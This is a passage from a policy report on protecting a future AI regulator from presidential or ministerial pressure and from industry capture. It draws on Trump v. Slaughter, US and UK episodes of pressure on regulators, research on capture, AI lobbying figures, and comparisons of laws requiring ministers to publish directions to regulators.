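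On 29 June 2026 the justices ruled against her by six votes to three. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts held that the protection was unconstitutional. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution vests the executive power in one president, who must see that the laws are carried out.
2. The president can't do this alone, so officials exercise the power on the president's behalf.
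3. The president can answer for those officials only if free to dismiss them. Roberts argued that the first Congress accepted this in 1789.
4. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies for penalties that can run to billions of dollars. These are executive powers, so its commissioners must be removable at will.

The 1935 ruling had rested on the premise that the FTC exercised no executive power. Roberts said the Court had long since stopped believing this, and the Court overruled what was left of the decision. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, wrote that the result was a president "with far greater power than ever before" (FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*). Trump already had much of that power in practice. The ABA Journal notes that the Court had let him remove members of other agencies through emergency rulings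 over the previous year or so.

The majority did not decide whether its general rule applies to the Federal Reserve. It said that some bodies might be exempt for historical reasons, and that the Fed might be one of them to the extent that it follows the tradition of the early national banks, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor, Vastly Expands Presidential Removal Authority* (2026) notes that it remains uncertain whether such an exception would also protect the Fed's work as a bank supervisor.

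On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in office while she fought her dismissal, for which Trump had claimed cause. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court Allows Trump to Fire FTC Member But Not Fed Director* describes the ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let her argue her side. Removal protection does little if a president can simply assert a cause, so a statute that offers it should also give the official a hearing before the dismissal takes effect.

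Under the Slaughter ruling, Congress can no longer make a US AI regulator independent by setting it up as a commission if the regulator could block a model's release or fine its developer. A commission was the usual alternative after the Court refused to protect a powerful agency's single director from being fired at will by the president. The three AI bills before Congress would in any case put their regulator inside the Commerce Department.

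The ruling may leave Congress a little room to protect a body that only tests models and reports what it finds. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may not be executive. He did not say that Congress could protect officials who have only those powers from dismissal, and Trump tested the point in 2025 by dismissing Alvin Brown, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board. Still, an American legislator who wants a protected body has a better chance if it only tests models than if it also enforces rules.

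### The December 2025 order on AI

Ten months after issuing Executive Order 14215, Trump used his authority over both commissions to advance his AI policy. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to stop states from regulating AI in ways the administration considers onerous. It uses "shall", whereas Biden's 2023 order on AI only "encouraged" the two commissions to consider using their powers.

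The FTC's chair had 90 days to issue a policy statement on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when that ban overrides state laws requiring models to alter "truthful outputs". The order therefore decided in advance that the ban overrides some state laws, and left the FTC to work out when. It left more open for the FCC, whose chair had to start a proceeding on "whether to adopt" a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Both chairs had to consult the president's special adviser for AI and crypto.

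The FTC published its proposed statement on 1 July 2026, more than three months after its deadline and two days after the Slaughter ruling, and invited comments until the end of the month. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that it appeared hours before a holiday weekend. Under the proposal, the FTC would pursue companies that secretly steer their systems' answers towards goals users haven't requested, including ideological ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026). In its announcement, the FTC (2026) cited the president's order and said that Colorado's AI law appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output. Colorado has since revised that law. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version of its statement by early December.

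The FCC's 90 days to open its proceeding start only when the commerce secretary publishes a list of objectionable state laws, and the FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding by early December.

Many of the objections to the FTC's proposal concern its legal basis. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) had warned in February that the agency has little power to override state law. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, told the FTC that its discussion of the subject was so brief that it might mislead companies and courts. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Trump could decide what the FTC would argue, but courts could still reject the argument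 because a policy statement does not bind judges.

This is the most open of the American episodes, because anyone can read the order, the proposal and the comments. But in the public consultation, critics were asking the FTC to withdraw a statement that the president had ordered its chair to issue, and he could dismiss the chair for withdrawing it. The order also did not require anyone to publish what the special adviser told the FTC when consulted.

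### Britain's competition authority

British ministers can do much the same without an executive order. In 2022, Marcus Bokkerink began a five-year term as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigates mergers and markets. On 21 January 2025, five days after the deadline for regulators to send in ideas for growth, the government announced that he was stepping down. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, said the next day that the government wanted somebody who shared its strategic direction. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair.

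The law lets ministers remove the CMA's chair for incapacity or misbehaviour, and nobody accused Bokkerink of either. But he resigned, so ministers did not have to show cause. Removal protection lets a chair refuse to leave, but few will do so when ministers control the body's budget and have made it plain they want someone else.

The effect of replacing the chair is unclear. In the following months the CMA promised faster merger reviews, and in March 2025 it closed a 15-month inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI after concluding that Microsoft did not control the company. The CMA gave legal reasons, which may well be the whole explanation. It had also begun to rethink its approach to mergers in November 2024, while Bokkerink was still chair, though this was a month after the prime minister publicly told it to take growth more seriously. A regulator that reaches a decision convenient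 to ministers just after they remove its chair can't prove that the two are unconnected, even if they are.

### An estimate of what pressure costs

In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), the economist Thomas Drechsel measured the effect of informal pressure. He used the daily diaries of American presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama to record every personal contact with a Federal Reserve official between 1933 and 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 such contacts, and Bill Clinton, who served longer, had six.

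Presidents also talk to the Fed for reasons other than political pressure, such as a banking crisis, so Drechsel started from an episode that historians understand well. Before the 1972 election, Nixon pushed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to make credit cheaper, and Nixon's tapes record him doing it. The two men had 17 contacts in the last quarter of 1971 alone.

Drechsel then built a statistical model of how contacts, prices, output and interest rates move together over time. He built in the assumption that the jump in contacts in late 1971 was mainly the result of political pressure. That let him separate pressure from other reasons for contact in the rest of the period, and trace what happened to the economy following the pressure.

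He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises the price level by more than 8%, with no lasting gain in output. Prices rise more than after an ordinary interest rate cut, apparently because people come to expect more inflation. This is the loss of credibility that the theory of delegation predicts.

The exact figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on one president in a decade that also had oil shocks. The diaries also miss attacks through the press, such as the false story Nixon's aides planted in 1971 that Burns wanted a large pay rise. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and nobody has a comparable estimate for safety regulators, whose failures are rarer and harder to count than price rises. Drechsel could do this work only because archivists had kept the presidents' diaries and opened them to researchers. A minister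 who pressed an AI regulator to go easy on a developer would probably have left office long before researchers could see similar records.

### What a publication rule would have caught

Suppose each of these governments had been under a strict duty to publish every formal direction to a regulator at once, with reasons.

| Episode | What the duty would have revealed | How the public learned more |
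|---|---|---|
| Nixon and the Fed, 1971 | Nothing | Tapes and diaries, years later |
| Net neutrality, 2014 | Nothing, because Obama only made a request | Press reports, a Senate inquiry and a records request |
| Executive Order 14215, 2025 | The order, but not how the White House uses it | Notes on changes to finished rules, and a budget database that OMB restored after a lawsuit |
| The CMA's chair, 2025 | Nothing, because he resigned | Ministers chose to explain |
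| The AI order, 2025 | The order, which the president published anyway | The FTC published its proposal for comment |

Publication duties apply to documents with legal force. In most of these cases there was no such document, because the government relied on the regulator to know what it wanted. The two American orders were public, but Trump had no reason to hide them, because he was advertising his control over the agencies to his supporters. He did the same with the instruction to remove diversity and misinformation from the government's AI risk guidance.

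### The case for presidential control

Defenders of Trump's policy argue that powerful officials should answer to someone voters elected. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Executive Order 14215 says the order makes all federal agencies "accountable to the American people". Roberts added, drawing on Alexander Hamilton, that people who share executive power can hide their mistakes behind each other, but everyone knows whom to blame when there is one president. He also doubted that independence produces neutral experts, writing that agencies free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. Zack Smith's conservative commentary on the ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), stresses that the power belongs to a president of either party.

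Liberals have made a version of this argument too. Elena Kagan, then a law professor who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, argued in her 2001 article *Presidential Administration* that presidential direction of agencies makes government more effective, and also more open because the public can see who is behind a policy. She accepted that Congress could shield independent agencies from presidential direction. As a justice, she joined Sotomayor's dissent.

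Net neutrality is probably the defenders' best example. Obama promised it as a candidate and asked for it publicly as president, so people who disliked the result knew whom to vote against. But the FCC, which adopted the rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 under Trump and restored them in 2024 under Biden, before a court struck them down in January 2025. An AI developer could not plan its testing around rules that changed this often, and the public could not rely on them.

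The accountability argument is much weaker for decisions about single companies. A voter has one vote every four years to judge a president on taxes, wars and everything else, so a president will hardly ever lose an election for going easy on one AI developer. The argument also covers only instructions that voters hear about, so people who accept it should want presidents to publish what they tell agencies to do, which Executive Order 14215 doesn't require.

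### Whether a direction power helps

If ministers will press regulators anyway, it might be better to give them a narrow power to issue directions and require them to use it publicly. The head of a regulator could then respond to a minister's phone call by asking for the request in writing. But the power might also add to the pressure, since a minister who can legally compel a regulator has more influence in a private call than one who can't. India's finance ministry got much of what it wanted from the central bank this way in 2018, without issuing a direction.

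Canada has tried something very close to the narrow, public version, for prosecutions. Its attorney general can direct the independent Director of Public Prosecutions on a particular case, but only in writing and with notice in the official gazette. In September 2018 the director refused to negotiate a settlement with SNC-Lavalin, an engineering company facing corruption charges. For months afterwards Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and his staff urged the attorney general, Jody Wilson-Raybould, to overrule the director. No attorney general had ever used the power in this way, and she refused. In January 2019 Trudeau moved her to another department, and a newspaper broke the story the next month. That August the ethics commissioner found that Trudeau had broken the conflict of interest law.

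The case supports arguments both for and against the power to direct prosecutions. Without that power, Trudeau's staff would have had no reason to press Wilson-Raybould. But they pressed a politician instead of the director of public prosecutions, and she knew that giving in would mean signing a public notice that overruled an independent official for the benefit of one company. The prosecution went ahead. The publication rule seems to have worked even though no notice was published, because it made the favour too embarrassing to grant. It would have failed if Wilson-Raybould had been more compliant, or if her colleagues had phoned the director instead.

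A direction power therefore makes political pressure public only if ministers find it harder to press the regulator privately than to issue a formal direction. The usual duty to publish directions has the opposite effect, because it makes formal directions harder to use and does nothing about private phone calls. An AI regulator's statute could make a direction the only way for a minister to instruct it, and require its head to record and disclose any attempt to influence a decision about a particular developer. The FCC's rule on White House contacts is a rough precedent, but an AI law should not let the participants judge which contacts are significant. Limiting the head to a single term, and requiring a published explanation whenever a head leaves early, would make an exit like Bokkerink's more awkward for ministers.

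None of these measures would cover a regulator that guesses what the minister wants and does it without being asked. Ministers also choose the regulator's head, so they can appoint someone who shares the government's views and doesn't need to guess.

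## Capture by industry, through the minister or the regulator

When a minister privately urges a regulator to go easy on a company, the company has often suggested it. The company may have made a good argument, but companies also win ministers over with jobs, money and flattery, and they can do the same to regulators.

### Telling capture from ordinary influence

Definitions of capture vary in how much they cover. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the economic research, used the word for any process by which special interests affect what the state does. On that definition, a charity that wins a new safety rule has captured something. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, are stricter. For them, capture means that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges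 it should therefore be able to do three things:

1. say what the public interest required, in terms that a critic could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry deliberately pushed for this, and that the push plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Many famous accusations of capture fail this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to share the railways' views. The letter shows only that Olney expected capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which suited the existing stations. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the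 same book, Moss and Carpenter report that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, and that there is no evidence of improper pressure from the stations.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a testing regime for AI models prevents £100 million of harm a year and costs £60 million, so the public gains £40 million. If developers persuade the regulator to weaken the tests so that they prevent only £75 million of harm, the public still gains £15 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture and suspect that it is common. If the tests become so weak that they prevent only £50 million of harm, the public loses £10 million a year and would be better off without the regime. They call this strong capture and think it is rare. They complain that critics who find any capture tend to conclude that the regulation should be abolished.

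The older theory of regulatory capture was mostly about established firms using rules to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter think "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or dropped, is now probably more common. People accuse AI companies of both.

### How firms win people over

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. His article became the founding text of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. ProMarket (2021) traces part of the argument to Mancur Olson, who explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a safety test costs five AI developers £20 million a year each and spares 70 million people £300 million of harm, so it is well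 worth having. Each developer would still spend a few million pounds to get rid of it, while each member of the public stands to lose only about £4 and will not take the time to defend it.

Companies also have information that officials need. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this, the speed of change and the concentration of money in a few companies make AI especially open to capture. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and those people have a stake in the answer. In a chapter of the Carpenter and Moss book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that a regulator of a complex industry may lean towards the firms even when it is trying to serve the public, because it has nowhere else to get the information. The public may still do better under such a regulator than with a ban or no rules.

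The pattern appears in American rule-making, where anyone may comment on a draft. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that comments from business influenced the final rules, while comments from others did not. Some of that influence could reflect better evidence in the business comments, which is McCarty's point.

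Firms can also influence regulators through the prospect of a job. In De Chiara and Schwarz's (2021) mathematical model, a firm may prefer to offer a lenient regulator a well-paid job later rather than a bribe now. Because the job is public and a bribe is secret, hiring the former official shows the next one that the firm rewards leniency. In the model, a rule that allows such moves depending on what the official reported about the firm usually works better than a blanket ban. A ban would also make hiring even harder for AI regulators that cannot match private salaries, because their staff could never return to industry. Critics of the revolving door have relied largely on anecdotes, though researchers have begun to measure it, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

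In Britain, people have moved between government and AI companies in both directions. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister set up what is now the AI Security Institute, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. The watchdog that vets former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for two years after he left office, a period that ended in July 2026. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI in December 2025. The Institute's first chief scientist and its chief technology officer had both worked at OpenAI before joining government. None of these moves shows that anyone softened a decision, and the Institute could hardly have tested frontier models without hiring people who had worked on them. But ministers as well as regulators now have reason to think of AI companies as future employers.

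James Kwak, a law professor, describes a subtler process, cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's view of the world and sincerely believe that they serve the public by acting on it. It involves no payment, so banning gifts or requiring a waiting period between government and industry jobs does not prevent it. The economist Luigi Zingales extends the worry to academics, whose apparently neutral advice may also lean towards the firms that fund or employ them. AI companies employ a large share of the leading researchers and supply many of the others with computing power.

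Dal Bó's review also covers threats. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might have to leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Such a threat works better on a minister, who has to explain lost jobs and services to voters, than on a regulator whose statute does not mention investment.

### Whether a direction cures capture or delivers it

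A minister with a direction power can order a stricter code or a proper investigation if a company wins over the regulator. But if the company wins over the minister, it gets what it wants through the same power, however good the regulator is.

The usual example of politicians correcting a captured regulator is the Minerals Management Service, the American agency that leased areas of seabed for offshore oil, collected royalties and inspected the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, broke the agency up within weeks. He didn't need a direction power because the agency was part of his own department. But Christopher Carrigan, who studied the agency for the Carpenter and Moss book, found that pressure to favour the industry had also come from voters and from elected politicians, who had given the agency aims that could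 conflict.

The EU's AI Act came close to being an example of the other kind. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules. Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, was a shareholder in Mistral and advised it. The final Act kept binding rules, though lighter ones than the European Parliament had wanted. On Carpenter and Moss's test, the lobbying is clear, the shift in policy is partial, and the cause is uncertain because the governments also had their own reasons for wanting European rivals to the American companies.

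How much a direction power helps a company depends on which way the minister can use it. Suppose a developer has a one in five chance of winning over the regulator and an independent one in five chance of winning over the minister. Suppose also that a minister it has not won over always spots a bad decision and uses whatever power the law provides.

| What the minister can do | Whom a developer must win over to get a test dropped | Chance of success | Whom it must win over to get a rival blocked |
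|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The regulator | 1 in 5 | The regulator |
| Overrule the regulator in either direction | The minister | 1 in 5 | The minister |
| Only make decisions stricter | Both | 1 in 25 | Either |
| Only make decisions more lenient | Either | 9 in 25 | Both |

In practice the chances would be closer together, because the same lobbyists make the same case to the minister and the regulator, and a busy minister misses a lot. But the direction of the effect holds. A minister who can only tighten regulation gives the public a second line of defence, while one who can only loosen it gives developers a second chance to weaken it. In Australia, the minister can start a financial investigation but not stop one, which protects the public. Section 44 of Britain's Online Safety Act, which on its wording lets a minister remove a particular measure from a code but not add one, is closer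 to a power only to loosen.

The last column shows the drawback of the protective design. A power that can only tighten regulation guards against corrosive capture, but it makes the older, anticompetitive kind easier because it would suit a developer that wanted to hold up a competitor.

### What studies of independent regulators have found

Most research on regulators' independence examines whether protection from politicians improves results. It measures capture only indirectly, when an industry's interests and a government's coincide.

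They coincided in European telecoms after the EU opened the market to competition. Governments still owned much or all of the old national phone companies, and regulators set the prices that new companies paid to deliver calls over the old networks. Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, collected 101 observations of these prices from the 15 EU countries between 1997 and 2003. They scored each regulator's formal independence from 0 to 12, with up to one point for each legal safeguard. They also controlled for how urban each country was, since networks cost less to run in cities.

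The average price was 1.07 euro cents a minute. With a regulator of average independence, a fully state-owned phone company received about 0.38 cents a minute more than a fully private one. One additional legal safeguard reduced that advantage by about 0.34 cents. Where the company was fully private, the regulator's independence made no measurable difference to the price.

These figures are less reliable than they look, because countries that give regulators more legal protection may differ in other ways that also affect prices. The study's attempt to correct for this uses each regulator's rank on its own index, which carries over much of the same problem. An earlier study of the same 15 countries in 2000 found that state ownership raised prices but that independence did not help. *Regulation and state ownership*, which covers 2000 to 2004, found only weak evidence that state-owned companies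 got better prices. Britain, which many experts considered the model of an independent telecoms regulator, had only a middling score for legal protection.

This motive is weaker in AI because few governments own AI developers, though the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The finding about private companies doesn't necessarily mean that independence would do little for an AI regulator. Edwards and Waverman warn that lobbyists can persuade a government to help a private firm too. Edwards and Rui de Figueiredo found signs of this in a separate study of the 50 American states, where the companies were private. Campaign contributions from each side of the industry helped to predict the network prices that regulators set.

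In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016), Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty studied the quality of regulators' work rather than prices, using 315 yearly ratings of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries between 2005 and 2014. The five-star ratings came from *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication that surveys lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities and adds its own staff's judgement. An otherwise average authority had a 20% chance of four stars or more, rising to just over 40% if its legal independence was in the top fifth. That was a bigger gain than 100 extra staff would bring, and many of these authorities had fewer than 100 competition staff in total.

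Formal duties to report to politicians did not improve the ratings and may have lowered them. Most of these duties were routine, such as submitting annual plans and budgets, so the result is a reason to be wary of paperwork but little evidence about a duty to explain a particular decision. The ratings are also biased, because many of the raters represent companies under investigation. But the publication says it gives higher ratings to authorities that pursue politically awkward cases, which a captured authority would avoid.

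Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, tested whether EU countries with more independent competition agencies attracted more foreign investment or had lower consumer prices. Across 432 observations from 27 countries between 1993 and 2009, independence had no significant effect on either. Both measures are only loosely connected to an agency's daily work, since a cartel case affects very few of the transactions that determine a country's price level. None of the other factors he tested explained foreign investment either. The results suggest that independence has no large effect on the whole economy, but he could easily have missed a moderate effect on the quality of decisions.

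The three studies therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, explain why the evidence gets weaker at each step from law to results: legal independence has to produce actual independence, which has to change decisions, which have to change results. Effects on results are hard to show for an AI safety regulator, because the result that matters most is the absence of a rare disaster. Its supporters will have to rely on evidence about decisions.

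The studies also do not rule out industry capturing the regulator directly. Koop and Hanretty caution that capture is much more likely in a regulator that oversees one industry than in a competition authority that covers the whole economy. A frontier AI regulator would have an even narrower remit, with perhaps half a dozen companies that matter. Gilardi and Maggetti point out that legal independence does not guarantee independence from the firms. A law can stop a minister from passing on a developer's request without limiting the influence of the developer's engineers, who meet the regulator's staff every week.

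### Industry influence over AI policy

The best-known study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. The experts worried mainly about weak or absent rules, and about rules that favor some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, which means getting officials to work on the problems the industry prefers. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academics, and nine the control of information. Seven mentioned the industry's prestige, and seven its influence over the media.

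The seventeen experts' opinions are a useful guide to where to look for capture, but they cannot show that it has happened. Most of what the experts described would leave no trace in a regulator's formal decisions. Agenda-setting works just as well on a minister drafting a statement of priorities as on a regulator.

OpenAI reported spending about $1.8 million on US federal lobbying in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same period, Anthropic's reported spending rose from about $0.7 million to a little over $3 million. Meta spent far more, about $26 million in 2025 across all subjects. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2025 that digital companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than two years earlier.

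The sums committed to elections are much larger. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state rules on AI, announced more than $100 million when it launched in August 2025, with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. The industry is divided, so politicians have more choice than Stigler's theory would predict. But both groups are trying to influence the people who would hold the power to direct regulators, whereas campaign money can't reach a regulator protected by fixed terms.

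Control of information may give industry more influence than money does. Private evaluators have even less power than the AI Security Institute to insist on seeing a model. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models carry out long tasks, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text. METR did not say that the review had changed its findings. But an evaluator that publishes something damaging risks losing access to the next model, and readers cannot tell how much this risk affects what it writes.

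This dependence weakens the case for relying on a minister to correct a captured regulator. A minister who suspects that the regulator has become too lenient needs evidence from someone else, but the other evaluators got their access from the same company. That company will also readily brief the minister.

### When companies ask for regulation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

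Capture is plausible in theory because complying with rules costs a large company a smaller share of its income than it costs a small one, so a large company can support rules that hurt it a little and its challengers a lot. The economist W. Kip Viscusi made this argument about American limits on cotton dust in factories. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and Viscusi inferred that they liked the barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rules could have lasted for other reasons, such as inertia, the difficulty of passing any law, or public support.

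Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that California's frontier AI law, which the company had supported, exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. His reply works well for small start-ups, but less well for a well-funded company just behind the leaders, or for developers who let anyone download their models and could not give a government the control over those models that it might demand.

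The charge is unproven on Carpenter and Moss's three standards. Congress has not passed the plan, so policy has not yet changed. Critics also need to say what the public interest requires instead, and "no new rules" is hard to defend if the risks are anything like what the companies themselves describe. Some of the proposals would be an odd choice for a company seeking an advantage, because evaluators inside its offices would see its secrets and failures, and the waiting period would apply first to whichever company was ahead.

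A company's private requests to change a draft law are better evidence of its intent than a public essay. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The next month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to lighten the AI Act, in particular so that the law would not treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. Altman may have sincerely wanted licences and thought the EU's categories were badly drawn, but his testimony alone would have given a misleading picture of what OpenAI wanted in practice.

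*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that governments should not create a central AI regulator, partly because AI companies and other groups could capture it. Lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies all stand to lose income to AI, and they could press the regulator to hold it back. This is a fair warning, since a minister would hear from those groups too. But it does not show that having no regulator would be better, which would require strong capture, in which the regulator does more harm than good.

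*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator for Britain that would apply principles to the most advanced AI development. Principles go out of date more slowly than detailed rules, but they leave more to the regulator's judgement. This raises the risk of capture, because a company with good access to the regulator gains more when its discretion is wide.

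Of Amodei's proposals, the power to block training would be the most useful to a company seeking regulatory capture. If it won over the president or the commerce secretary, it could ask for a rival's project to be stopped on safety grounds, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress probably could not put that power beyond the president's control. The evaluators inside the companies would offer some protection because they would give the government its own evidence about every developer. A minister who stopped one company's training without such evidence, while a competitor with similar results carried on, would have difficulty defending the decision in court.

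## Publishing directions

A company that has persuaded a minister to direct a regulator in its favour has good reason to want the direction kept out of public view. Most laws that let ministers direct a regulator also require them to publish the direction. But that duty can range from publishing the full text and reasons within days to including one line in a yearly report.

### What to publish

Readers may learn very little from the text of a direction alone. An order to "delete paragraph 14 of the draft code" looks the same whether the minister acted on an intelligence report or on a call from a developer. Reasons help because anyone can compare them with the grounds in the statute. Section 44 of the Online Safety Act requires the minister to give reasons, but section 5 of the Communications Act 2003, which covers networks and radio spectrum, does not.

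On technical subjects, publishing the regulator's advice would be even more useful. Few readers could judge whether dropping a test for frontier models is safe, but anybody can understand that the regulator's scientists advised against it. When Australia's government overrules its central bank, the bank's objections go before Parliament, but the Online Safety Act seldom does the same for Ofcom's.

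None of the laws compared below requires the minister to disclose who asked for a direction, but other laws show that such disclosure is possible. In Ireland, companies and campaign groups that lobby ministers must file a return three times a year saying whom they contacted, about what, and what result they wanted. In the United States, the White House office that reviews draft rules publishes a log of its meetings with outsiders about each rule. British departments list ministers' meetings with outside organisations every three months, often with only a few words on the purpose. An AI law could require every direction to include a list of the contacts that the minister and their advisers had about its subject in the previous six months.

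Three peers, led by Viscount Camrose, raised a related question about the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government wanted the power to make essential services refer some purchases to ministers, who could then order the services not to use the vendor. According to the House of Lords list of amendments, the peers wanted ministers to report which orders came from these referrals, and why.

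### When and where

Publishing a direction before it takes effect gives people a chance to change it. Of the laws compared here, only Canada's telecoms statute guarantees this, by requiring the government to publish a draft first. Australia's deadlines start after the minister has given a direction, and the direction may not reach Parliament for two months or more.

The Online Safety Act requires ministers to publish directions "as soon as reasonably practicable". This allows faster publication than a fixed deadline would, but ministers can argue about what is practicable. An AI law could require publication as soon as practicable and within a fixed limit, such as seven days.

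Section 5 of the Communications Act requires the minister to publish directions in whatever way seems suitable for reaching the people likely to be affected. It sets no deadline and doesn't require the minister to lay directions before Parliament. A notice to a few telecoms companies might satisfy the publication requirement.

Publishing a direction also doesn't ensure that Parliament knows about it. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Twelfth Report* examines a similar problem with the home secretary's power to make concessions outside the Immigration Rules, which can have much the same effect as changing the rules. The Home Office publishes the concessions, but the government doesn't have to inform Parliament of them. The committee asked whether the department could do more to alert MPs, peers and the public. An AI regulator could keep a public register of every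 direction it receives and send each new entry to the relevant committees. If the statute gave the regulator its own duty to publish, a minister could not delay publication by doing nothing.

### What ministers may withhold

The table covers the Bill's power to direct regulators separately from its power to order companies to stop using a vendor. The government tabled the vendor power in August 2026. According to Business Quarter, the Lords are due to examine the Commons' amendments on 7 December, so the Bill's wording could still change.

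| Law | What the minister publishes | Where and when | Grounds for withholding | What the public learns of a secret direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act, section 44 | The text and reasons | In public and before Parliament, as soon as reasonably practicable | National security, public safety, foreign relations | That it exists, the kind of code, and why it is secret |
| Communications Act, section 5 | The text | Wherever the minister thinks it will reach those affected, with no deadline | National security, foreign relations | Nothing |
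| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, directions to regulators | A copy, which may omit details | Before Parliament | National security; for details, also unreasonable commercial harm | Nothing |
| The same Bill, vendor directions to companies | A notice with the recipient, a summary and reasons | In public, as soon as practicable | National security, unreasonable commercial harm | The remaining parts of the notice, and a yearly count |
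| ASIC Act, section 12 (Australia) | The text | In the gazette within 21 days, then before Parliament within 15 sitting days | None | Not applicable |
| Telecommunications Act (Canada) | The draft, then the final text | In the gazette and before Parliament, at least 40 sitting days before it takes effect | None | Not applicable |

The Australian and Canadian powers do not require secrecy because they cover general policy, which ministers seldom need to hide. But a British minister can direct a regulator about an urgent threat, so some exemption from publication is reasonable.

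The Bill gives the public more information about orders to companies than about orders to regulators. If a minister secretly tells a water company to stop using some software, the government must normally publish a notice and count the order in a yearly report. If the minister secretly tells Ofcom to stop inspecting a data centre, neither rule applies. A supplementary memorandum on the UK Parliament's page for the Bill presents the notice and the yearly report as the way to scrutinise orders to companies. The government has therefore accepted that it can publish both without endangering security, and it could easily extend them to orders to regulators.

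In all four British rows of the table, the minister who gives the direction also decides whether to withhold it. The Online Safety Act has a different rule for the statement in which Ofcom explains why its terrorism or child abuse code needs no changes after a review. Unless the minister overrules Ofcom in time, Ofcom must publish the statement, and the minister can only ask it to remove sensitive passages. An AI law could apply this rule to the regulator's advice on any direction, so that the minister could withhold the advice only if the regulator agreed.

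### Letters between ministers and their most senior officials

British civil servants also use the word "direction" for a minister's order to spend money against official advice. The published letters about these orders are the best-tested model for publishing directions to a regulator.

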